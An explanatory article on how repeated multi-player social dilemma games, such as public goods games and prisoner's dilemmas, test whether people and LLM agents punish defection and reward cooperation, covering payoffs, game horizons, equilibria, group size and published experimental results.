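# Testing whether agents punish defection and reward cooperation with repeated multi-player games

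## The game and what the test is meant to show

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group gains by holding back, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone contributed. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study social dilemmas with simple games in which players earn money or points. When the same players meet over many rounds, they can respond to earlier moves by turning on someone who took advantage of the group or favouring someone who helped it. Researchers therefore use repeated games to test whether agents punish defection and reward cooperation. The agents may be people, programs that learn by trial and error, or large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM agent receives the rules and the history of play as text and returns a move.

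A player cooperates by making a move that costs them something and benefits the group, and defects by making a move that benefits them at the group's expense. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 7,100 participants, defines cooperation more briefly as choosing collective over individual benefit. Both words describe the player's move, whatever the motive, so a player may cooperate out of calculation or defect out of confusion.

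### The dilemma for two players and for many

The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Because defection earns more in either case (game theorists say that it dominates cooperation), two players who reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) point out in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that the dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs, not on these particular numbers. The literature labels the payoff for mutual defection "punishment", but the label doesn't mean that either player has punished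 the other.

The public goods game carries the same conflict over to larger groups. Each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r, the multiplier, and divides the result equally among all N players, including those who paid in nothing. Player i therefore earns

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (r/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

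The fraction r/N is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back for every token in the pot. A player who contributes one more token gets back r/N, so the player loses by contributing if r/N is below 1. The group as a whole receives r for that token, so it gains if r is above 1. The game is a social dilemma when both conditions hold.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of 4 players, each with an endowment of 20 tokens. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot holds 60, each contributor earns 24, and the fourth earns 20 + 24 = 44. The fourth player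 is a free rider, someone who contributes little or nothing but receives an equal share of the pot.

Experimenters often remove the choice of amount and let players contribute either everything or nothing. The public goods game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma for many players, with contributing as cooperation and keeping the tokens as defection. With the numbers above, the payoffs are:

| Other players who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from free riding |
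|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Free riding earns 12 tokens more in every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives three conditions for this kind of dilemma, and the example meets them all: every player earns more as more of the others cooperate, defecting always earns more than cooperating, and the group's total earnings rise whenever a player switches from defection to cooperation. Here the total rises from 80 to 128 in steps of 12.

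Recent experiments with LLM agents use still smaller versions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Each player earns 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if none do, while a lone free rider earns 2. The game in *The Memory Curse* (2026) also has three players who each keep or contribute a single point, but its instructions label the moves A0 and A1 and don't use the words "cooperate" and "defect".

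All-or-nothing moves make it clear who defected, but it can be unclear when players choose how much to contribute. In an example from CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version with Fehr and Gächter's numbers, each player starts with 20 tokens and the pot holds 60. A player who put in 15 tokens earns 29, and one who put in 5 earns 39. Whether contributing 5 of 20 tokens counts as defection depends on the cutoff that the researcher or the other players use.

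### Repeated games and strategies

A stage game is the single game that players repeat every round, and the repeated game is the whole sequence, with each player's earnings summed over the rounds. Fehr and Gächter kept the stage game constant by handing out 20 new tokens every round. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten LLM agents start with 10 tokens each and decide every round what share of their current wealth to contribute, at a return of 0.3. Earlier earnings therefore change the later stakes, so readers need to look at contributions as shares of wealth as well as amounts.

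A strategy in the repeated game is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history of play. Rossetti and Hilbe describe such strategies as contingent plans. Two players with two moves each can produce four outcomes per round, so a complete strategy for a ten-round game has to cover 349,525 histories. One play of the game passes through only ten of them, so a test that infers strategies from observed moves relies on a very small part of each plan.

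Four simple rules recur in this literature. The last column of the table shows six rounds of moves by a player following each rule against an opponent who defects only in round 3 (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | Rule | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | C C C D C C |
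| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever | C C C D D D |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are history-dependent strategies, because the next move depends on what the other player did before. The method described here goes back to computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, which matched programs against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and made tit-for-tat famous. The table shows why a test needs a defection. If the other player had cooperated in round 3 as well, three of the four rows would be the same, and no statistical analysis could distinguish a player who would never retaliate from one who would retaliate and never forgive.

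In a public goods game with variable contributions, the corresponding pattern is conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others have contributed more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, collected a schedule from each participant showing how much they would give for different contributions by the rest of the group. About a third of the schedules showed complete free riding and half showed conditional cooperation. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. So there is good reason to expect that people's moves, at least, depend on what others do. This does not settle how strong the dependence is or whether the result should be called punishment.

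### Equilibrium as a yardstick

Agents' moves can be compared with what game theory predicts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round of the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. The repeated game may have others, because players can threaten to stop contributing. Suppose three players contribute everything and will stop for good if the fourth ever free rides. The fourth gains 12 tokens in the round when it defects and loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32), so whether the threat deters it depends on how likely further rounds are.

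A threat matters only if the player would carry it out. Theorists therefore often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points the players would never reach if they all followed their strategies. Grim trigger can meet this requirement in the public goods game, because once the others have stopped contributing, no player gains by contributing alone. Tit-for-tat generally fails it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, each then alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round. Over a long game, the injured player would have earned more by ignoring the defection and continuing to earn 3 per round.

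Retaliation is only sometimes in a player's own interest, and a test can make use of this. Fehr and Gächter told their participants that the game would last exactly ten rounds and, in half the conditions, let them pay to reduce another player's earnings (costly punishment). If all players are rational and care only about money, and all know this, the subgame perfect prediction is that nobody contributes or pays to punish in any round. Fehr and Gächter chose this design so that any punishment they observed would need some explanation other than material gain.

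Theory is less helpful in games without a known last round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue, but they note that unconditional defection by everyone is also a subgame perfect equilibrium. The rules alone don't determine which of the two a given group of agents will settle on, so one has to run the game to find out.

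### The inference from moves to dispositions

Researchers want the test to support a claim about the agent, for instance that it tends to punish defectors. The test gives them a record of moves, and inferring a claim about punishment from that record takes four steps.

1. *A player defects.* This step fails if the others do not see the defection or do not take it for one.
2. *The others respond to the defector's cost.* They may defect in turn (withheld cooperation) or use costly punishment if the rules provide for it. The trouble here is the target: in a group of three or more, withheld cooperation hurts the loyal contributors along with the free rider.
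3. *The response depends on the defection.* Without it, the same players would have moved differently. The step fails if they would have made the same moves anyway.
4. *The agent has a disposition to punish,* which would appear again with other partners and in other games. The step fails if the response belongs to one set of payoffs, one form of instructions or a handful of unusual groups.

The third step is easy to skip, because a fall in contributions after a defection looks like retaliation whatever caused it. Even explicit punishment can occur without a defection causing it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes LLM agents in a four-player, ten-round public goods game with costly punishment. Some of them punished the most conspicuous contributor from the start, regardless of the history of play.

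*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence from people on the fourth step. Online participants played eight prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in their payoffs, and stated how they would respond to a first mover who cooperated and to one who defected. More than 70% changed their strategy at least once across the eight games, and the share who cooperated only with a cooperator ranged from 27% to 48%. This conditional cooperation was more common when defecting brought a smaller gain or did the other player more harm. These were single games without feedback, so they do not measure retaliation over time, but the results make it risky to label someone a conditional cooperator or a free rider based on one game.

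The inference to reward has the same form. If agents respond to a player's cooperation by cooperating in turn or by paying to raise that player's earnings, and this response depends on the cooperation, then they have a disposition to reward. This is harder to establish in practice. When everyone cooperates, an agent that keeps cooperating might be rewarding the others, or it might cooperate whatever they do. Comparing how the agent treats cooperators and defectors helps only in part, because it might punish defectors without rewarding cooperators. It would also help to know how the agent treats a player it has no information about.

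Tewolde and colleagues report a similar comparison. In one set-up, LLM agents met new partners every round and could see those partners' past moves. The agents defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, which fits punishment. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, the opposite of what we would expect if they were rewarding cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because partners lacked a history only in the first round, and the agents may have become less cooperative as the game went on.

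### Who plays, and why AI developers want to know

Most of the evidence on punishment and reward comes from people, recruited among students or through online platforms. Computer scientists have run the same games with programs that follow fixed rules and with programs that learn from their payoffs. LLM agents are the newest subjects, and some studies compare them with human data. For example, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) places LLM agents in the networks of an earlier human experiment and examines the group's cooperation rate separately from the conditional cooperation of individuals. It makes sense to separate them because a group can have a 50% cooperation rate either when half its members always cooperate and the other half always defect, or when all its members react to one another and happen to cooperate half the time.

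The question matters to developers of AI agents because LLM agents are beginning to act in commerce, trading and business decisions for different users, whose interests may conflict. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and found that all except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected in single-round dilemmas. When the same agents played repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, their average earnings rose from 7% to 59% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation. Repetition does not change the game played in each round, so it gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate only if other agents later treat cooperators differently from defectors.

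A developer thus has reason to worry about several kinds of agent. In the four-player example, an agent that always cooperates can earn 24 tokens a round while a free rider in its group earns 44. Agents that always defect earn 20 each when grouped together, though they could have earned 32 each by cooperating. An agent that punishes contributors may do more damage than either, since it gives the others a reason to stop contributing.

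## The length of the game and how it ends

Retaliation lowers a self-interested player's payoff now and can raise it only later, so its value to that player depends on how many rounds remain. A game's horizon is its number of rounds and what the players know about that number. Experimenters often choose the horizon without much comment, although it determines which moves count as rational and how much experimenters can infer from a result.

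### A known last round

In Fehr and Gächter's game, all four players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can reward or punish them after round 10, so players who care only about their own earnings contribute nothing in that round. They foresee this in round 9, and since nothing they do then can change what the others contribute in round 10, they contribute nothing in round 9 either. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call reasoning from the last move to the first "backward induction", and the resulting collapse of cooperation "unravelling".

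*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among LLM agents, gives a short proof for a donation game, in which a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to help another player. In the last round, the donor earns −c by helping and 0 by refusing. If everyone will refuse from the next round on, whatever happens today, then today's choice doesn't affect the donor's future earnings, and the choice is again between −c and 0. The proof works only if, at every step, today's choice has no effect on later play.

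The game still unravels with a costly punishment stage if players care only about their own earnings. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, for example, a player can spend one token to remove three from another player. A free rider in Fehr and Gächter's game gains 12 tokens, so at that rate the other three players could remove more than the gain by spending five tokens between them. If the free rider believed that they would do so, contributing would be the better choice even in round 10. But the punishers decide after the contributions are in, and they get nothing back for tokens they spend in round 10. They will therefore not punish, and the free rider knows this. Since nobody contributes or punishes in round 10, punishment in round 9 cannot influence anything later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

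The argument can fail if a few players would punish even when doing so lowers their own payoff, because they make the threat of punishment credible. Punishment in the last round is therefore useful evidence about motives.

### Cooperation despite a known end

Two results from the 1980s show how cooperation can be rational in a game with a known last round. In both, a player's current move still affects later play.

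Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna (1985) studied stage games with several equilibria. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but either can also call the round off, in which case both lose 2 points. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is both players calling the round off, because a player whose partner does so loses 2 points in any case. In a two-round game, the players can then plan to cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and call it off otherwise. Following the plan earns each player 3 + 1 = 4 points, while defecting in round 1 earns 5 − 2 = 3. The threat to call off round 2 is credible because neither player can gain by departing from it alone.

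The standard public goods game has one equilibrium per round, with or without a punishment stage, so this exception does not apply to it. It can apply to games with a threshold, where the group receives nothing unless contributions reach a certain total.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) kept the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but let players be unsure about each other. Suppose a player in a ten-round game thinks that the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The player could cooperate until the partner defects or round 10 arrives, and defect from then on. Against tit-for-tat, this plan earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 14 from defecting throughout. Against a partner who always defects, it earns 1 point less than defecting throughout, because the player cooperates in the first round. The plan is therefore better than constant defection if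 the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

A selfish partner who understands this has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since an early defection would reveal that they are selfish and end the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the initial doubt, not on the length of the game. Selfish players may therefore cooperate for most of a long game and stop near the end. A fall in cooperation as a known last round approaches is an endgame effect, and it is weak evidence about whether the earlier cooperation came from goodwill or calculation.

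### A random end

Experimenters can avoid a known last round by drawing lots after every round to decide whether the game continues. If the continuation probability is δ, the expected number of further rounds after any round is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose all N players in a public goods game follow grim trigger, contributing their whole endowment e for as long as everyone does. Each earns r × e per round while cooperation lasts. A player who free rides saves e but loses their own share of it, (r/N) × e, so the gain is e × (1 − r/N), once. In each later round the player earns e instead of r × e, a loss of (r − 1) × e. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

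(r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − r/N

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (N − r) / (r × (N − 1))

For N = 4 and r = 1.6, the right-hand side is 2.4/4.8 = 0.5. The one-off gain from defecting equals the loss in each later round (12 tokens), so the threat works if the players can expect at least one more round on average. The three-player game of Tewolde and colleagues, with a multiplier of 1.5, has the same threshold, and its 80% chance of another round is well above it.

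Including the first round, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, but individual games vary a great deal.

| Continuation probability | Average number of rounds | Games that reach round 5 | Games that reach round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 81% | 63% |

This is a practical problem for a test of retaliation. If the experimenter plants a defection in round 5 and δ is 0.8, about 59% of games end before then, and only about a third of all games reach round 6, where the response would appear.

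### What the folk theorem means for a test

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria in a game with a random end. The folk theorem is roughly that any pattern of play can arise in equilibrium if δ is high enough and the pattern gives every player more on average than they could secure with everyone else against them. In Fehr and Gächter's game without punishment, a player can always secure 20 tokens by contributing nothing, so any feasible pattern that gives everyone more than 20 qualifies.

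Some of these patterns are quite unfair. Suppose three players contribute everything in every round and tolerate a fourth who never contributes. The contributors still earn 24 tokens each. A contributor who stopped would gain 12 tokens once (36 instead of 24), but would lose 4 tokens in every later round if the other two then stopped as well. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.75, so at δ = 0.8 a group that lets a free rider contribute nothing for the whole game may be playing as rationally as one that retaliates at once.

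Constant defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Rational, self-interested agents could therefore cooperate fully or not at all at δ = 0.8, so a researcher can't infer unselfishness from full cooperation or a failure to understand the game from its absence.

Comparing several values of δ is more informative. In this game, some equilibria include contributions if δ is above 0.5, but none do if it is below 0.5. Selfish agents who understand the game should therefore contribute nothing at δ = 0.25 and may contribute at δ = 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues found that the effect of repetition on their LLM agents was insensitive to δ, which is hard to explain if the agents were making this kind of calculation.

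A random end also means that costly punishment can be self-interested, whereas punishment in the last round of a fixed-length game would need a social motive. Suppose the group will stop contributing if nobody punishes a free rider. At δ = 0.8, each member expects four more rounds and stands to lose 4 × 12 = 48 tokens, so even a selfish player might pay five tokens to prevent that loss.

### Four ways to set the end

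Most experiments use one of the four arrangements below. The predictions are for selfish players who know that the others are selfish too, in a stage game with a single equilibrium.

| Arrangement | What players know about the end | Prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known end | The exact number of rounds | No cooperation and no costly punishment | Cooperation may fall because the end is near or because players respond to free riders |
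| Hidden fixed end | That the number is fixed, but not what it is | Depends on their guesses | The researcher does not know the guesses |
| Random end with a stated probability | The chance of another round | No cooperation below the threshold, many equilibria above it | Many games are short, and players may misread the probability |
| Nothing said | Nothing | Depends on their guesses | There is no benchmark unless the researcher asks what players expect |

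A hidden fixed end lets the researcher compare all groups at, say, round 8, because every group plays the same number of rounds. But players respond to how long they expect the game to last, so the planned length doesn't affect their choices if nobody tells them what it is.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had to correct their own work on how the game ends. The first version of the paper described a repeated prisoner's dilemma of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with an upper limit that the players knew. Rational players would defect in every round of such a game, just as they would if they knew its exact length, because they can reason backwards from round 15. They therefore compared their seven language models' cooperation with a prediction of constant defection. When they checked the implementation, they found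 that every game had run for exactly 15 rounds and that the prompt included the current round number but no information about when the game would end.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the backward-induction benchmark because it assumes that players know which round is last, and the models had no way of knowing that the game would end after round 15. In the valid responses, the cooperation rate was 94.5% in rounds 1 and 2 and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. The first version of the paper treated this cooperation as a departure from equilibrium, but if the models expected the game to continue, conditional cooperation could itself have been an equilibrium. The lack of an endgame effect is uninformative for the same reason that the benchmark did not apply.

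Researchers can also combine a fixed number of rounds with a random ending. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) guaranteed 200 rounds and then continued with a probability of 0.75 after each round, which adds three rounds on average. This produces long records without a known last round. For most of the game, the guaranteed rounds also make the threat of retaliation much stronger than a 0.75 chance of continuing would on its own, since a player in round 1 is certain of 199 more rounds.

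Researchers who compare games with a fixed end and a random end should match their expected lengths and report the results separately. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a fixed game of 50 rounds and a random one with a 5% chance of ending after each round. The random game lasts 20 rounds on average, and the paper does not report results for the two games separately, so its results don't show how the models respond to a known end.

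### How people respond

Pedro Dal Bó (2005) made a cleaner comparison with students, who played prisoner's dilemmas that either had a known length or ended at random after the same number of rounds on average. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reprints his results and repeats the design with six language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of cooperative moves over all rounds.

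| Ending | Average length | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 1 round | 1 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Random, δ = 0 | 1 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Known, 2 rounds | 2 | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 2 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Known, 4 rounds | 4 | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 4 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated much more when the game ended at random than when it had a known number of rounds and the same average length. They cooperated even more when δ, the probability of another round, was higher. In the game with four known rounds, cooperation fell from about 35% in the first round to 11% in the last. This is a clear endgame effect, although 35% is far above the zero that backward induction predicts for selfish players.

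With practice, people move closer to the prediction, but slowly. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which participants played many games with changing partners, each with a known length of four or eight rounds. Participants came to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperated as long as the partner did, up to some round, and defected from then on. As they gained experience, the first defection moved to an earlier round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) summarises this literature as showing that cooperation in the final round usually settles between 10% and 20%. A single ten-round game with inexperienced players therefore measures behaviour before much of this learning has taken place.

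For games with a random end, the standard reference is a 2018 review by Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled data from many prisoner's dilemma experiments. They found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not make most people cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is still the better choice for a player who is quite unsure what the partner will do.

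With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. But a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect does better with grim trigger only when δ is at least 0.6. The gap is much wider in the four-player public goods game. A player who contributes in round 1 gives up 12 tokens for certain, and gains from later cooperation only if all three others also follow grim trigger. If each does so with probability p, contributing is worthwhile when p³ ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.5, the player has to be certain of all three. At δ = 0.8, p must be at least 63%, and a p of 50% is enough only when δ is at least 0.89. An experimenter who picks a δ slightly above the equilibrium threshold should therefore expect little cooperation, and its absence would be weak evidence about whether the players are willing to retaliate.

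### How language models respond

The language models in the table also cooperated more when the end was random, but the single-round results make it unclear why. A game with one known round and a game with no chance of continuing offer the same incentives. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated in 16% of moves in the first and 33% in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future in the prompt may be enough to trigger cooperation. Individual models differed widely: from the first game to the second, cooperation rose from 37.5% to 100% for Claude 3.5 and from 25% to 62.5% for Claude 3.7, but fell from 12.5% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Each of these percentages is based on only 32 moves. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 increased cooperation by ten percentage points among people but made no difference to the models as a group.

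Models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a written rationale from Google's Gemini for a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini took this to mean that the game would last four rounds on average, and cooperated to build a long relationship. The correct average is 1.3 rounds. With these payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation at δ = 0.75, which would give an average of four rounds, but not at the game's actual δ of 0.25. One rationale doesn't show how common the mistake is, but it is a reason to ask agents how many rounds they expect before interpreting their moves.

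The most evidence on games with a known end comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompt gave the current round and the total, as in "round 1 of 10". The table shows cooperation rates for some of the models, pooled over several kinds of social dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
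| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none in round 10. This drop is too large to be due to chance, even though Affonso ran only one game per combination of model, game and opponent for the more expensive models. The models' opponents explain the slower decline before that. They were fixed programs, some of which defected often, so a model that responds to defection will cooperate less after round 1 whether or not it takes the end of the game into account.

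Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. The comparison fits, but the choice of opponents allows a simpler explanation. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger follow the same rule in the last round as in earlier ones, so the most profitable plan against either is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. That plan requires only one step of reasoning about the end of the game, and a model could follow it without being able to extend the reasoning back to round 9.

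Affonso's reading of the Claude results is more open to question. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, and Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation in itself. Across all rounds, however, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and only 4.5% of the time after a defection, and it seems to have followed much the same rule in the final round. Affonso acknowledges that the model may not have been inclined to apply backward induction, and the data cannot distinguish this from a lasting preference for cooperation. The prediction of zero cooperation also needs some care, because the pooled games include a commons game with many equilibria, where the usual unravelling argument does not apply.

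A smaller result is consistent with Gemini's. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that had restrained itself for the other player's benefit, but in the final round chose exactly the move that would be best for itself if the game were played only once. The paper interprets this as altruism that fades continuously as the end approaches, but a switch in the last round is better evidence of a sudden change than of a gradual one.

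In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, by contrast, Po Han Teo found no last-round defection. Teo used the four-player public goods game and versions of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He told some agents that the game had ten rounds and others that it had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the end was random. The type of ending did not affect contributions by the smaller models or those without instruction tuning. At each model size, contributions rose over the ten rounds by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while those of human participants in the same game fell by 0.91.

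Teo then told the agents that the current round was the final one. The largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that the model recognises whether a game is finite or open-ended but does not reason from its position within the game. On this view, Affonso's models defected at the end because they are larger and more capable.

Capability may well be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 is a far stronger model than Qwen 2.5 and did not defect at the end either. The two experiments also differ in several other ways that could produce the same contrast:

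- Affonso's prompt stated the round number every time. Teo's ordinary prompt did not, so an agent had to count the past rounds to work out where it was.
- Teo's final-round prompt announced a ten-round game and the final round, but listed only two past rounds. An agent might reasonably have been unsure what to make of this.
- Teo asked for a number and nothing else. Affonso's models could write out their reasoning before choosing, which gives a model more opportunity to notice that a last-round defection has no consequences.
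- Affonso's larger models mostly chose between two moves against fixed programs, whereas Teo's agents chose an amount from 0 to 20 in groups of four.

A researcher could find out which difference matters by giving the same models both prompts, with a complete history and a correct round number, and separately varying whether the models are allowed to reason. Until someone does this, the lack of an endgame effect in Teo's data is weak evidence that small models cannot reason about a known end, and the drop in Affonso's data is good evidence only that some larger models defect when told plainly that they are in the last round.

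## Three or more players and changing partners

In a two-player game, a player who answers a defection by defecting hurts only the player who defected. With three or more players, the same response also hurts the others, and the record of moves becomes harder to interpret.

### What retaliation does in a group

In the earlier example from Fehr and Gächter's game, three contributors earn 24 tokens each and a free rider earns 44. If one contributor retaliates by keeping their tokens in the next round, the free rider's earnings fall by 8, to 36. But the two remaining contributors also lose 8 each, while the retaliator gains 12 and looks exactly like a second free rider in the record.

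One retaliator is also too few to make free riding unprofitable, because the free rider still earns 36, more than the 32 that everyone would earn under full cooperation. If a second contributor stops, the free rider's earnings fall to 28. Contributors would therefore have to retaliate together, but they choose at the same time and don't know who will join in. Whoever goes first risks setting off retaliation by the others, who may mistake the move for ordinary defection.

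Players may not know who defected. Some experimenters show every player's move, while others show only the total contribution or the number of cooperators. A player in a pair can work out the other's move from the total, but a player in a larger group can tell only that somebody held back. A researcher then can't describe that player's response as aimed at a particular person.

### The number of possible histories

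A strategy with one round of memory must specify a move for every possible outcome of the previous round. If players can tell each other apart, N players with two moves each can produce 2^N outcomes. If they see only how many cooperated, each player can distinguish 2N outcomes, because they know their own last move (two possibilities) and the number of cooperators among the others (N possibilities, from 0 to N − 1).

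| Players | Outcomes if players can tell each other apart | Outcomes if they see only the number of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |

In a ten-round game, each player makes only nine moves that respond to an earlier round. In a group of five identifiable players, the previous round has 32 possible outcomes, so a player can respond to at most nine of them. The number is usually far smaller, because a group that settles into defection keeps repeating the same outcome. In a group of four, the previous round has 16 possible outcomes, and there are 65,536 ways to assign a move to each, leaving aside the first move. If players see only the number of cooperators, there are 256 ways. Analysts therefore usually use only the number of cooperators, which assumes that a player reacts the same way no matter who defects.

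With three or more players, tit-for-tat is no longer a single rule. In a group of four, a player could cooperate if at least one, at least two or all three of the others cooperated in the last round. A player following the strictest version retaliates against a single defector, while one following the mildest tolerates two. A player who keeps cooperating after one other player defects may therefore still retaliate when two do.

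*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shortage of observations by having language models write their strategies as computer programs. The researchers could then run each program against all 5,461 sequences of cooperator counts that it might face in a four-player game of seven rounds. There would have been 299,593 sequences if the programs could tell which opponents had cooperated. When instructed to serve the group in the public goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote programs that were on average closest to the strictest rule, which cooperates only after all three others have done so. Programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were closer to the mildest rule. This method shows what a written strategy would do in situations that never arise in play, but a model that makes a new choice each round may not behave like the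 program it would write.

### What stays constant when the group grows

The theory does not generally predict that larger groups cooperate less. When an experimenter adds players to a public goods game, either the multiplier or the return per head has to change. Under the threshold formula from the previous section, the effect of group size on cooperation reverses depending on which one changes.

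| Game, with 20 tokens per player | Multiplier | Return per head | One-off gain from free riding | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 10 players, same multiplier | 1.6 | 0.16 | 16.8 | 12 | 0.58 |
| 10 players, same return per head | 4 | 0.4 | 12 | 60 | 0.17 |

If the multiplier stays fixed as the group grows, each contributor gets back a smaller part of their own contribution, so free riding becomes more tempting. If the return per head is fixed instead, the temptation stays the same, but the group has much more to lose if cooperation collapses.

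Experiments with people, several of which Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) review in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, have also produced mixed results on group size. Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton (2015) compared groups of four and eight and found that the larger groups cooperated more when the return per head was low and less when it was high. Johannes Diederich, Timo Goeschl and Israel Waichman (2016) compared groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found more cooperation in larger groups. Anyone who reports a group-size effect therefore needs to say what they held constant as group size changed.

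### An experiment with a constant threshold

Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed a game in which the equilibrium threshold doesn't depend on group size. In its basic version, every player earned 14 points if all cooperated and 10 if all defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6, whether the group had two members or nine. Between these extremes, earnings rose in proportion to the share of the others who cooperated. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium for every group size at any δ above 0.5.

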